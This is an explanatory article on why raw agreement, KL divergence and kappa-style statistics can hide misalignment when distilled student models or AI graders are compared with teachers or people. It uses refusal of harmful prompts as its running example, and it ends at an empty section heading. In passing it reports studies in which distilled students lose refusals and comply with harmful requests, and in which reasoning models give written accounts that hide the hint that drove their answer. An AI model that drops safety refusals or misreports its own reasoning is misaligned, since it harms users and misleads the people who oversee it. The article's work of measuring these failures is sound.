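# When high agreement between student and teacher models hides misalignment

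## What an agreement figure compares

An agreement figure is the share of cases in which two parties give the same output. AI developers rely on such figures in two settings. In distillation, they train a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run, and then count how often the two give the same answer. In automated grading, they have a model grade the outputs of other models and count how often its grades match those given by people. A figure near 100% does not prove that the student can replace the teacher, or that the grader can replace people. Either model can still fail in every case that matters, as a small example shows.

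Suppose a teacher receives 10,000 ordinary prompts. It refuses 100 because they ask for help with something harmful, and answers the other 9,900. Three students have learned from this teacher. Student A never refuses. Student B refuses 50 of those 100 prompts and 50 that the teacher answers. Student C refuses all 100 and another 100 that the teacher answers.

| Student A | Student refuses | Student answers |
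|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses | a = 0 | b = 100 |
| Teacher answers | c = 0 | d = 9,900 |

| Student B | Student refuses | Student answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses | a = 50 | b = 50 |
| Teacher answers | c = 50 | d = 9,850 |

| Student C | Student refuses | Student answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses | a = 100 | b = 0 |
| Teacher answers | c = 100 | d = 9,800 |

Cell a is the number of prompts that both models refuse, b the number that only the teacher refuses, c the number that only the student refuses, and d the number that neither refuses. Raw agreement is (a + d) / (a + b + c + d), which is 99% for all three students. The missed-refusal rate, b / (a + b), is the share of the teacher's refusals on which the student complies. It is 100% for A, 50% for B and 0% for C. Each student disagrees with the teacher on 100 prompts, and raw agreement is the same whether those prompts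 fall in b or in c.

A refusal rate of one in a hundred is plausible. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) found refusals in 1.9% to 5.7% of three OpenAI models' replies to general traffic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Refusals are rarer on medical questions, where *HealMed* (2026) reports explicit refusals in 0.44% of GPT-4o's answers and 0.06% of GPT-5.4's. A student that never refuses would match GPT-5.4's choice between answering and refusing on 99.94% of those medical questions.

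Some real student models resemble Student A, too. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to reproduce the verdicts of Llama Guard 3, a larger model that labels prompts as safe or harmful. About two thirds of the training prompts were labelled "safe". Without a step that gives the rarer harmful categories extra weight, one student moved towards labelling everything safe, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

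### How a student learns from a teacher

A classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer and reports the most probable one. The other probabilities are also informative. In an example from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a model given a picture of a BMW assigns a very low probability to "garbage truck" but a far lower one to "carrot". An ordinary training label for the picture contains only "BMW". The teacher's full set of probabilities, called soft labels or soft targets, also ranks the wrong answers, and distillation trains the student to match that set.

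A good teacher is often so certain that the small probabilities hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten them: they divide the scores from which the model computes its probabilities by a number T, the temperature, and do the same for the student. Where correct labels exist, the student can learn from those too. In the form that Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, the quantity that training tries to make small is

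loss = α · [−log q(y)] + (1 − α) · T² · [−Σⱼ pⱼ(T) · log qⱼ(T)]

Here y is the correct label and q(y) is the student's probability for it. pⱼ(T) and qⱼ(T) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to answer j at temperature T, and α sets the balance between the two brackets. The first bracket shrinks as the student gives the correct label more probability, and the second shrinks as the student's probabilities get closer to the teacher's. The factor T² keeps the balance steady when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the label term. Stanton and colleagues wanted to study imitation by itself, so in their main experiments they set α to zero, which removes the correct label from the loss.

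In a language model the possible answers are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model makes a new prediction after each one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split the second bracket, at T = 1, into the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change, and the KL divergence between teacher and student. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the KL divergence. Developers who can see only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, train the student to predict the teacher's replies token by token, as if they were the correct answers.

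### Top-1 agreement and KL divergence

Fidelity is how closely a student reproduces its teacher's behaviour. Stanton and colleagues measure it in two ways that have become standard. Top-1 agreement looks only at the most probable answer on each of n items:

top-1 agreement = (number of items on which teacher and student have the same most probable answer) / n

Average KL divergence compares all the probabilities:

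average KL = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to answer j on item i. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows quickly when the student thinks unlikely what the teacher thinks likely.

Top-answer agreement and KL divergence can rank the same two prompts in opposite order. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. On one prompt, the teacher refuses with probability 0.51 and the student with probability 0.49. Their top answers differ, but the KL divergence is a negligible 0.0008. On another prompt, the teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.60. Their top answers agree, but the KL divergence is 0.459. If replies are sampled from these probabilities, as is common in chatbots, the student complies with the second request 40 times in 100 and the teacher once.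 *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the top answer cannot change while the KL divergence is below half the square of the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities. That limit is 0.480 for the second prompt, so the guarantee holds even though the student complies far more often than the teacher.

KL divergence reflects this change, which top-1 agreement misses, but averaging can hide it. If the divergence is 0.459 on 100 prompts and zero on the other 9,900, the average is 0.0046, which few readers would find alarming. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) compares ten models with versions that approximate part of the calculation to save compute. At one setting, average KL ranges from 0.0008 to 0.0089, and top-1 agreement ranges from 95.8% to 98.7%.

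The same KL value can correspond to different amounts of changed behaviour. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals, which correspond to the teacher here. The rate at which the top token changed scaled with the square root of KL, but the ratio between the two varied fourfold across models and texts. Among pairs of copies from different models and texts whose rates of change differed by at least 10%, the copy whose top token changed more often had the lower KL in 11% of cases.

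### Graders and the people they stand in for

A grader is a person or a model that scores another model's outputs; an AI grader is also called an LLM judge. To check an AI grader, developers have people label a sample of the same outputs and count the matches. The people's labels replace the teacher's in the two-by-two table, and agreement is calculated the same way. If people flag 100 replies in 10,000 as harmful, a grader that never flags anything agrees with them 99% of the time.

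The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that report raw agreement between AI graders and medical experts, with values from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. Whether a grader passes can depend on the choice of statistic. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which tests AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, set an agreement threshold of 0.7 without specifying which statistic it applied to. All four of its AI graders reached the threshold on raw agreement, but only one reached it on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

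*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a real case close to Student A, in which the models are graders. AI graders screened BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs, for pairs that people would reject. Some graders agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, more than the 93.4% for a panel of five people. The grader with the best combined score for finding bad pairs agreed on only 90.1%, so anyone choosing a grader by agreement would have passed it over.

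### Matching the teacher, being right, behaving as intended

Whether a student model matches its teacher, whether it is right, and whether it behaves as its developers intended are separate questions, but one number is easily mistaken for an answer to all three. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists top-1 agreement with the original model among its "alignment metrics", and the healthcare review classes agreement with experts as "human alignment". It helps to use "fidelity" for the match with the teacher, "accuracy" for the match with the truth, and "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, whether or not the teacher's behaviour does too.

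A student's accuracy does not show its fidelity, or how closely its answers match the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on a test set of 10,000 images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained by itself and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft targets. These error counts don't determine how often the large network and the distilled one disagree. They disagree on 7 images if the small network repeats all 67 errors and adds seven of its own, and on 141 if they never get the same image wrong.

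Fidelity does not reveal accuracy either. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed copies of two language models with the originals. On a test where each question is passed or failed, a copy's score equals the original's score plus the share of questions that only the copy gets right, minus the share that only the original gets right. KL divergence tracked the sum of those two shares, which is the share of questions whose outcome changed, but it hardly tracked the difference between them, which determines the change in score. Among the 17 copies closest to one original, benchmark score had a rank correlation of 0.00 with KL divergence and −0.04 with top-1 agreement.

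A student can score well on fidelity while doing what nobody intended. On an independently labelled test, da Cruz Filho and colleagues' teacher model stopped 73.6% of the harmful prompts, and one of its students stopped 70.8%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have let through the other 26.4%. The researchers did not use the teacher to label the test because every score would then have measured agreement with the teacher, and a perfect copy would have scored 100%.

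Low agreement with the teacher can also be desirable. *SafeSteer* (2026) deliberately steered a teacher so strongly towards refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned to be safer without picking up this habit, so its low fidelity on those instructions was intended. The worked example can be read the same way. If the teacher's 100 refusals had been mistakes, triggered by alarming words in innocent questions, Student A would be the best of the three and Student C the worst, but the counts in the tables would be the same.

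*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues on these grounds that developers should classify a student's departures from its teacher as harmful, acceptable or corrective, and should not assume that a student that keeps the teacher's headline score has also kept its other behaviour. Refusal is an obvious example of behaviour that could be lost. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

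### What goes into the figure

An agreement figure depends on five things, any of which can make it misleading: the items compared, the rule for counting two outputs as the same, how often each model gives each answer, the errors of the model used as the reference, and the context in which the outputs are produced.

Agreement depends on which items are in the test set. On a set made of the 100 prompts the teacher refused and 100 drawn at random from the rest, Student A's agreement drops to 50%, B's drops to about 75%, and C's rises slightly to about 99.5%, though the students have not changed. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) accordingly computes agreement on refusals over prompts near the boundary of what is safe. The size of an item matters too. If the items are tokens and disagreements are independent, a student with 99% agreement has about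 a 13% chance of reproducing a 200-token reply exactly.

An agreement figure depends on the matching rule, which has to settle whether a reply such as "I can't do that, but here is something similar" is a refusal. Kireyev ran two automatic refusal detectors, and they agreed on 89% of first replies. For GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, the second detector counted as compliance 82% of the replies that the first had counted as refusals, probably because that model tends to decline softly. In the worked example, the difference that matters involves only 1% of the prompts, so detectors that disagree on 11% would obscure it. Chance also affects agreement. One prompt in Kireyev's data appears word for word in ten conversations with the same model, which refused nine times and complied once. If the model's true refusal rate on that prompt is 90%, one reply from it and one from a perfect copy would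 match only 82% of the time.

The rates at which a student gives each answer can be enough to produce a high agreement figure, as they are for Student A. They can also cause errors that have little to do with what the student has learned to recognize. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the data they used to distill a digit-reading student. The student still classified about 98% of the test images correctly, but only 87% of the threes. Most of its errors came from one internal setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. Raising that setting cut its errors on threes from 133 to 14.

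The reference can be wrong, and a student that repeats its mistakes then gets a higher agreement figure. Human labels can also be wrong. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI grader judged whether replies broke a set of rules. The grader agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. When two people disagreed, at least one of them must have been mistaken, if the question had a right answer.

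Top-1 agreement and KL divergence for language models usually compare the two models' next tokens after identical preceding text, as Felicio does. In use, however, a student continues from its own words. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, after which the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue. High agreement on the teacher's text therefore doesn't show what the student will do after a sentence the teacher would never have written.

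## How rare behaviour and unequal rates distort agreement and kappa

Student A's 99% agreement comes entirely from the two models' refusal rates. The standard correction is to calculate how much agreement those rates would produce by themselves and count only the agreement beyond that. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic for this in 1960, called kappa, which became the usual choice. Xie's *Agree or Disagree?* cites a count of more than 3,300 articles that referred to Cohen's paper between 1994 and 2009, over ten times as many as for the next most popular index.

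Unlike raw agreement, kappa separates the three students. But it depends heavily on how rare refusals are. It also stays the same if you swap teacher and student, so it cannot show whether a student is too cautious or too compliant.

### Cohen's kappa

Let N be the number of prompts, p the teacher's refusal rate, (a + b)/N, and q the student's, (a + c)/N. If the student refused at its usual rate but without any regard to what the teacher did, both models would refuse a share pq of the prompts and both would answer a share (1 − p)(1 − q). Chance agreement is the sum of the two:

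chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two models actually cover:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the student and teacher always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

| | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Missed-refusal rate |
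|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 99% | 99.00% | 0 | 100% |
| Student B | 99% | 98.02% | 0.49 | 50% |
| Student C | 99% | 97.04% | 0.66 | 0% |

So far kappa does well. It puts the students in the right order and gives A no credit at all. Substituting the cell counts shows where the values come from:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

A student that never refuses has a = 0 and c = 0, so the numerator is zero and kappa is zero, however high the raw agreement. If the teacher never refuses in the sample either, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and kappa is undefined. When d is far larger than the other three cells, as it is for any rare behaviour, the formula is close to 2a / (2a + b + c). Kappa then depends almost entirely on the prompts that at least one model refuses, which number 150 of the 10,000 for Student B and 200 for Student C.

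Researchers often use verbal labels to describe kappa values. On the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, B's agreement is "moderate" and C's is "substantial". Xie compares this scale with two from textbooks. A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on one textbook scale and "very good" on the other. None of the three scales adjusts for how common the behaviour is.

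### The kappa paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways kappa differs from what people expect of a measure of agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with tables of 100 items each. Four of those tables appear here, with "yes" in place of "refuses".

| Both say yes (a) | Only first says yes (b) | Only second says yes (c) | Both say no (d) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
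|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 60% | 0.24 |

The first two rows show the better-known one, the kappa paradox, in which agreement is high but kappa is low. Both pairs of raters agree on 85 of 100 items. When yes and no are about equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. When yes dominates, chance agreement is 78% and kappa is only about 0.32, because the raters gain just 7 of the 22 percentage points available above chance.

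The effect is large for behaviour as rare as refusal. Student C refuses everything its teacher refuses and about 1% of everything else. Suppose these rates stay fixed while the test set changes. If the teacher refuses half of the prompts, C's kappa is 0.99. If the teacher refuses one prompt in a hundred, kappa is 0.66, and at one in a thousand it is 0.16. Raw agreement falls only from 99.5% to 99.0%, and the missed-refusal rate is zero throughout. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, an epidemiological article, describes the same strong dependence of kappa on how common a characteristic really is.

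A developer can therefore raise C's kappa from 0.66 to 0.99 just by adding many harmful prompts to the test set. In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens list non-random sampling as one of these errors because it can substantially bias the estimate. Developers have good reasons to test on extra harmful prompts, but the resulting kappa does not apply to ordinary traffic.

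The last two rows of the table show the second paradox. Both pairs of raters agree on 60 items. In the third row, each rater says yes 60 times. In the fourth, one says yes 75 times and the other 45 times, yet kappa is higher even though they disagree about how common "yes" is. This is again due to chance agreement. The raters in the fourth row would match less often by chance, so the same number of matches is further above chance.

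### The prevalence and bias indices

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin showed in 1993 how both paradoxes follow from two simple quantities. The prevalence index measures how far the shared answers lean to one side, and the bias index measures how far the two parties' overall rates differ:

PI = (a − d) / N

BI = (b − c) / N

"Bias" here means only a difference in rates. It follows from the definitions of p and q that p + q − 1 = PI and p − q = BI, and so 2p − 1 = PI + BI and 2q − 1 = PI − BI. Chance agreement can be rewritten as ½[1 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1)], which gives

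chance agreement = ½(1 + PI² − BI²)

Putting this into the formula for kappa and doubling top and bottom produces the identity that Byrt and his colleagues found:

kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the raw agreement minus one. Kappa would equal PABAK if the prevalence index (PI) and bias index (BI) were both zero. For Student B, PABAK is 0.98, PI is (50 − 9,850)/10,000 = −0.98, and BI is 0, so the identity gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.9604) / (1 − 0.9604) = 0.0196 / 0.0396 = 0.49, as before.

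The effect of each index is easier to see after a small rearrangement:

kappa = 1 − 2(1 − raw agreement) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The numerator of the fraction is twice the disagreement rate. If that rate is fixed, a stronger lean to one side increases PI², which shrinks the denominator and lowers kappa. This is the first paradox. The second is that a difference in rates increases BI², which enlarges the denominator and raises kappa.

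When agreement is high, PI can affect kappa far more than BI can. The difference between b and c can't exceed their sum, so at 99% agreement BI is at most 0.01 and BI² at most 0.0001, while PI² can be as high as 0.98. If all 100 of Student B's disagreements are moved into cell b, the teacher refuses 150 prompts and the student refuses only 50 of them. PI doesn't change and kappa rises only from 0.495 to 0.496, but the missed-refusal rate rises from 50% to 67%. If all 100 are moved into cell c instead, kappa is again 0.496, but the student misses no refusals.

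Marginal bias therefore explains almost none of Student C's lead over Student B. C has 100 shared refusals and B has 50, so C's prevalence index is slightly less extreme, at −0.97 against −0.98. When the index is this close to its limit of −1, a difference of 0.01 is enough to raise kappa from 0.49 to 0.66.

### Kappa is the same in both directions

Swapping b and c does not change kappa. This is reasonable for two doctors who read the same X-rays, since neither is the reference for the other, but a teacher is the reference for its student.

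Suppose a more cautious teacher refuses 200 prompts in 10,000, and a fourth student, D, refuses only 100 of those and nothing else.

| Student D | Student refuses | Student answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses | a = 100 | b = 100 |
| Teacher answers | c = 0 | d = 9,800 |

Student D's table is Student C's with b and c exchanged, so raw agreement is again 99% and kappa is again 0.66. But C refuses everything it should and some harmless prompts too, while D complies with half of the requests its teacher would refuse. A report that gave only the two agreement statistics would not distinguish them, and both would have "substantial" agreement with their teachers on the Landis and Koch scale. D misses as large a share of the refusals as B does, but its kappa is clearly higher.

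The quickest way to see the direction is to print b and c. The usual way to test it is older than kappa. Quinn McNemar's test, from 1947, sets aside the prompts on which the two parties agree. If they refuse equally often overall, each remaining prompt is as likely to fall in b as in c, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic measures how far the split departs from even:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

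If the underlying rates are equal and there are more than a handful of disagreements, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. A split of 60 to 40 gives 4, just above that threshold. Students A, C and D all score 100, which rules out equal underlying rates, and the sign of b − c shows which party refuses more often. Student B scores 0 because the test compares only total refusals, and B offsets the half of its teacher's refusals that it misses by refusing 50 harmless prompts. The statistic also grows with the sample. A 52% to 48% split gives 0.16 with 100 disagreements and 16 with 10,000, so a very small difference in rates can produce a significant result.

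### Disagreement that runs one way

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which the direction of disagreement matters more than the amount. Young gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Automatic classifiers then judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint, and counted it as "faithful" if it did. "Faithful" here describes a model's account of its own thinking, not its resemblance to a teacher.

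One classifier was a pipeline that searched for 38 text patterns and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4. They agreed on 73.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.28. These overall figures hide a lot, as three of the five types of hint show: a suggestion from someone such as a professor (sycophancy), an answer visible in grading code (grader), and an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation (unethical).

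| Hint type | Both "faithful" | Only pipeline | Only Sonnet | Both "unfaithful" | Raw agreement | Kappa | McNemar χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 56.5% | 0.06 | 877.0 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 80.8% | 0.42 | 12.7 |
| Unethical | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 82.3% | 0.35 | 147.8 |
| All five types | 6,439 | 2,046 | 722 | 1,069 | 73.1% | 0.28 | 633.3 |

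The grader and unethical rows show the first paradox in real data. Agreement is higher on the unethical hints than on the grader hints, but kappa is lower because "faithful" verdicts make up a larger share. In the sycophancy row, however, 883 of the 885 disagreements are cases where Sonnet called the reasoning unfaithful and the pipeline did not. The pipeline also flagged 54 of the 937 cases that Sonnet called unfaithful.

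Young attributes the gap to two different definitions of acknowledging a hint. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the problem, and says it also arrives at B. The pipeline counts this as faithful because its patterns match the mention of the professor. Sonnet's verdict depends on whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and here the model presents its own analysis as the reason. Both definitions are reasonable, but the choice between them moves Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh among the 12 models.

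Skew explains only part of the low kappa of 0.28. With both indices at zero, 73.1% agreement would still give a kappa of just 0.46. The two classifiers disagree substantially, and attributing the low kappa to the kappa paradox would overlook the fact that they define "faithful" differently.

### When one class fills the sample

Skew is much stronger in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), where Jack, Lehman and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic for product recommendations. When neither company's model recommended a brand, the researchers recorded the stage at which each model failed: the brand never came up, it appeared in the search results but not in the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it. The two models failed at the same stage in 95.1% of 7,763 combinations of prompt and brand.

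For both models, however, about 96% of the failures belonged to the first stage. With three categories, chance agreement is the sum of three products of rates instead of two. Here it comes to 93.0%, and kappa is 0.29. Jack and colleagues call kappa the "more honest" figure, and another count in their data supports this. Of the 450 cases in which at least one model got past the first stage, the two models' stages matched in 67 (14.9%).

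They put more weight on the fact that agreement rises steadily from 81.2% for the best-known brands to 99.6% for small regional ones. They argue that it would be flat if the 95.1% were merely a by-product of skew. This is not a convincing defence of the agreement figure, because the share of cases in which neither model ever mentioned the brand rises in step, from 76.8% to 99.6%, and chance agreement must rise with it. The data do show that both models overlook obscure brands, but they give little sign that the models' failures are otherwise similar.

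Their comparisons of models from one company also show that pairs with similar raw agreement can have different kappas. Three pairs of Anthropic models have agreement between 94.9% and 95.7%, but their kappas are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.61.

Young and Moody (2026) report a more extreme case in *Code as a Weapon*. They had five AI models judge whether each of 6,675 prompts, drawn from eight public collections of malicious requests, asked for working code or only for knowledge. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters and computes chance agreement from the pooled rate of each label. In four of the collections, more than 99% of the prompts were labelled requests for code by majority vote. Average agreement between judges on those four ranged from 85.0% to 98.9%, yet kappa was slightly negative on every one, from −0.081 to −0.006.

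RedCode, the collection with the lowest value, shows how this happens. All five judges chose "code" on 100 of its 160 prompts, and on each of the other 60, exactly one chose "knowledge". "Code" therefore received 740 of the 800 votes, which makes chance agreement 86.1%, just above the observed 85.0%. Kappa is negative because no two judges ever chose "knowledge" for the same prompt. If each judge had chosen it at random at the overall rate of 7.5%, about eight prompts would have received two or more "knowledge" votes.

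Two of these collections also appeared in an earlier release of the prompt bank, which five other models had labelled. Both panels labelled every prompt in these two collections "code", so their agreement is 100% and Cohen's kappa is undefined.

A negative kappa can also result from just a few items. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had a language model summarise the legal issues in Italian tax-court decisions, and two tax law experts scored the results from 1 to 5. The experts gave the same score for form on 78.6% of 28 issues and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was −0.11.

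The experts' average scores, 4.86 and 4.93, are enough to reconstruct the table. Both experts gave a 5 to 22 issues, the first alone gave a 4 to four issues, and the second alone gave a 4 to two. Their agreement was 78.6%, just below the 80.6% expected by chance. They never gave a 4 to the same issue, but with so few 4s, the expected number of such overlaps is only 0.29. If the second expert had given one of those 4s to an issue that the first also scored 4, agreement would have been 85.7% and kappa 0.26, which would have moved the result from "worse than chance" to "fair" on the scale of Landis and Koch.

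### Artefact or true report

Piccioli and colleagues regard their kappa of −0.11 as a textbook case of the paradox, and Young and Moody say the same of their four collections. On this view, a low kappa under heavy skew is an artefact that makes good raters look unreliable. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) argue for this view at length in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials and agreed 84.2% of the time on whether each trial had randomised individuals or communities, but their kappa was only 0.042. Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa, perhaps in all cases, with Gwet's AC1, whose correction for chance agreement shrinks when one answer dominates.

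Zec and colleagues' own data give reasons to hesitate. One evaluator classified all 57 trials as "individual", so that person's kappa with either of the others is zero, for the same reason as Student A's. Nothing in the ratings shows that this evaluator could have recognised a community trial. The evaluators also classified each trial's design, with 71.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.23. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the rarer designs from the common one. If so, the low kappa was correct and the percentage agreement was misleading.

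Some researchers defend kappa's dependence on the observed rates. Xie reports Werner Vach's view that this dependence is the purpose of kappa, since the rates determine how impressive a given level of agreement is. Xie also cites Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda, who hold that a kappa of zero means either that the raters do not detect the differences among the cases or that the cases hardly differ. If the cases hardly differ, a low kappa correctly indicates that the sample contains little evidence about the rare class.

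Xie finds this "hardly convincing", because one would expect some reliability when two qualified professionals agree on 70, 80 or 90% of cases. That argument depends on already knowing that the raters are qualified. A low kappa on a lopsided sample is no reason to doubt raters who are known to be good, but when their quality is being tested, high agreement on the same sample is no evidence of it, as the example of Student A shows.

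Three of the other collections in Young and Moody's prompt bank contain a real mixture of code and knowledge requests, and on those the same five judges reach kappas of 0.66, 0.77 and 0.91. These results are good evidence that the judges can tell the two kinds of request apart, and that the negative kappas elsewhere don't reflect their ability. The 98.9% agreement on the most lopsided collection doesn't add to this evidence, because it would be much the same if every judge labelled everything as code. Young and Moody propose that wherever one label takes up more than 95% of a collection, researchers should report raw agreement alongside kappa or instead of it, and flag the skew. Reporting both is sensible, but replacing kappa with raw agreement would bring back the figure that makes Student A look excellent.

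Kappa can be well above zero even when scores are skewed. Piccioli and colleagues' experts also scored the model's legal language, and their averages were again close to the maximum, at 4.89 and 4.79. Agreement was 89.3% and linearly weighted kappa was 0.63. The experts' few low scores for legal language mostly fell on the same issues, but their low scores for the form of the summaries never did. With 28 issues, either result could be due to chance.

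The same shortage of cases affects tests of a student on ordinary traffic. A random sample of 500 prompts contains about five that the teacher refuses. Suppose it contains exactly five, and that Student B also refuses two prompts the teacher answers. B's kappa is 0.24 if it refuses one of the five and 0.72 if it refuses four. A student that refuses half of such prompts overall will refuse one or fewer, or four or more, of the five more than a third of the time.

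A larger sample reduces the noise in kappa, but very different errors can still produce the same value. On 10,000 prompts, the teacher refuses 10, and Student C refuses those 10 and 101 others. Raw agreement is 99.0% and kappa is 0.16. Both figures are the same for another student that refuses only 10 of the 111 prompts its teacher refuses, and no others. That student misses 91% of its teacher's refusals, whereas C misses none, so C's low kappa is an artefact of rarity.

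## Alternatives to kappa and what each one hides

Because of such artefacts, statisticians have proposed many replacements for kappa. Some define chance agreement differently, while others ignore chance and measure agreement on each answer separately. The table applies the best-known replacements to Students A, B and C, and to Student D, which complies with half of the requests that its more cautious teacher refuses. All four students match their teachers on 99% of prompts.

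| Measure | Student A | Student B | Student C | Student D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Scott's pi | −0.005 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.005 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| PABAK | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Positive agreement | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Negative agreement | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
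| Youden's J | 0 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | undefined | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Researchers often use PABAK or AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox. Both give the student that never refuses the same score as the student that keeps every refusal.

### Four definitions of chance agreement

Scott's pi, PABAK and AC1 have the same form as kappa and differ from it only in what they take chance agreement to be. Let m be the average of the teacher's and the student's refusal rates, (p + q)/2. The rearranged formula for kappa then covers all four:

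coefficient = 1 − 2 × (disagreement rate) / K

Here K depends only on the prevalence index PI and the bias index BI.

| Coefficient | What happens by chance | Chance agreement | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each party refuses at its own rate | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 − PI² + BI² |
| Scott's pi | Both refuse at the same average rate | m² + (1 − m)² | 1 − PI² |
| PABAK | Both toss a fair coin | ½ | 1 |
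| Gwet's AC1 | Each party guesses on some prompts only | 2m(1 − m) | 1 + PI² |

Scott's pi, from 1955, is older than kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020) explains that kappa allows the two parties to have different rates, while pi assumes that they share one. That assumption is odd for a teacher and a student, because a change in the refusal rate is one of the things a developer wants to detect. For rare behaviour, the assumption makes almost no difference. Student A scores slightly below zero because two models that each refused 0.5% of prompts at random would agree a little more often than A and its teacher do.

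Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same quantity as pi, the pooled coefficient. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that, with complete data and simple matching, the two differ only in how they treat small samples. Chance agreement is calculated by drawing two verdicts from the pooled set with replacement for pi and without replacement for alpha. If one party gives the rare answer once in ten items and the other never does, pi is −0.05 and alpha is exactly 0. With 10,000 prompts the gap is negligible. Alpha can also handle missing verdicts, any number of raters and partial matches, which explains much of its popularity, but none of this changes how it responds to a rare answer.

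PABAK sets chance agreement at 50% however the two parties answer, so it gives the same information as raw agreement on a different scale. If there are more than two possible answers, it sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of answers.

AC1 adds very little to this. PI² lies between 0 and 1, so K lies between 1 and 2, and AC1 must fall between one minus twice the disagreement rate and one minus the disagreement rate. At 99% agreement, AC1 is therefore between 0.98 and 0.99 whatever the student does with harmful prompts, while kappa can range from just below 0 to 0.98. To four decimal places, AC1 even ranks the students in the wrong order, with 0.9899 for A, 0.9898 for B and 0.9897 for C.

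PABAK and AC1 remove the paradox by weighting the common answer by its share of the sample. Both models answer at least 9,800 of the prompts, so the 100 that the teacher refuses hardly affect the score, and neither coefficient distinguishes Student A from Student C.

### Measuring each answer separately

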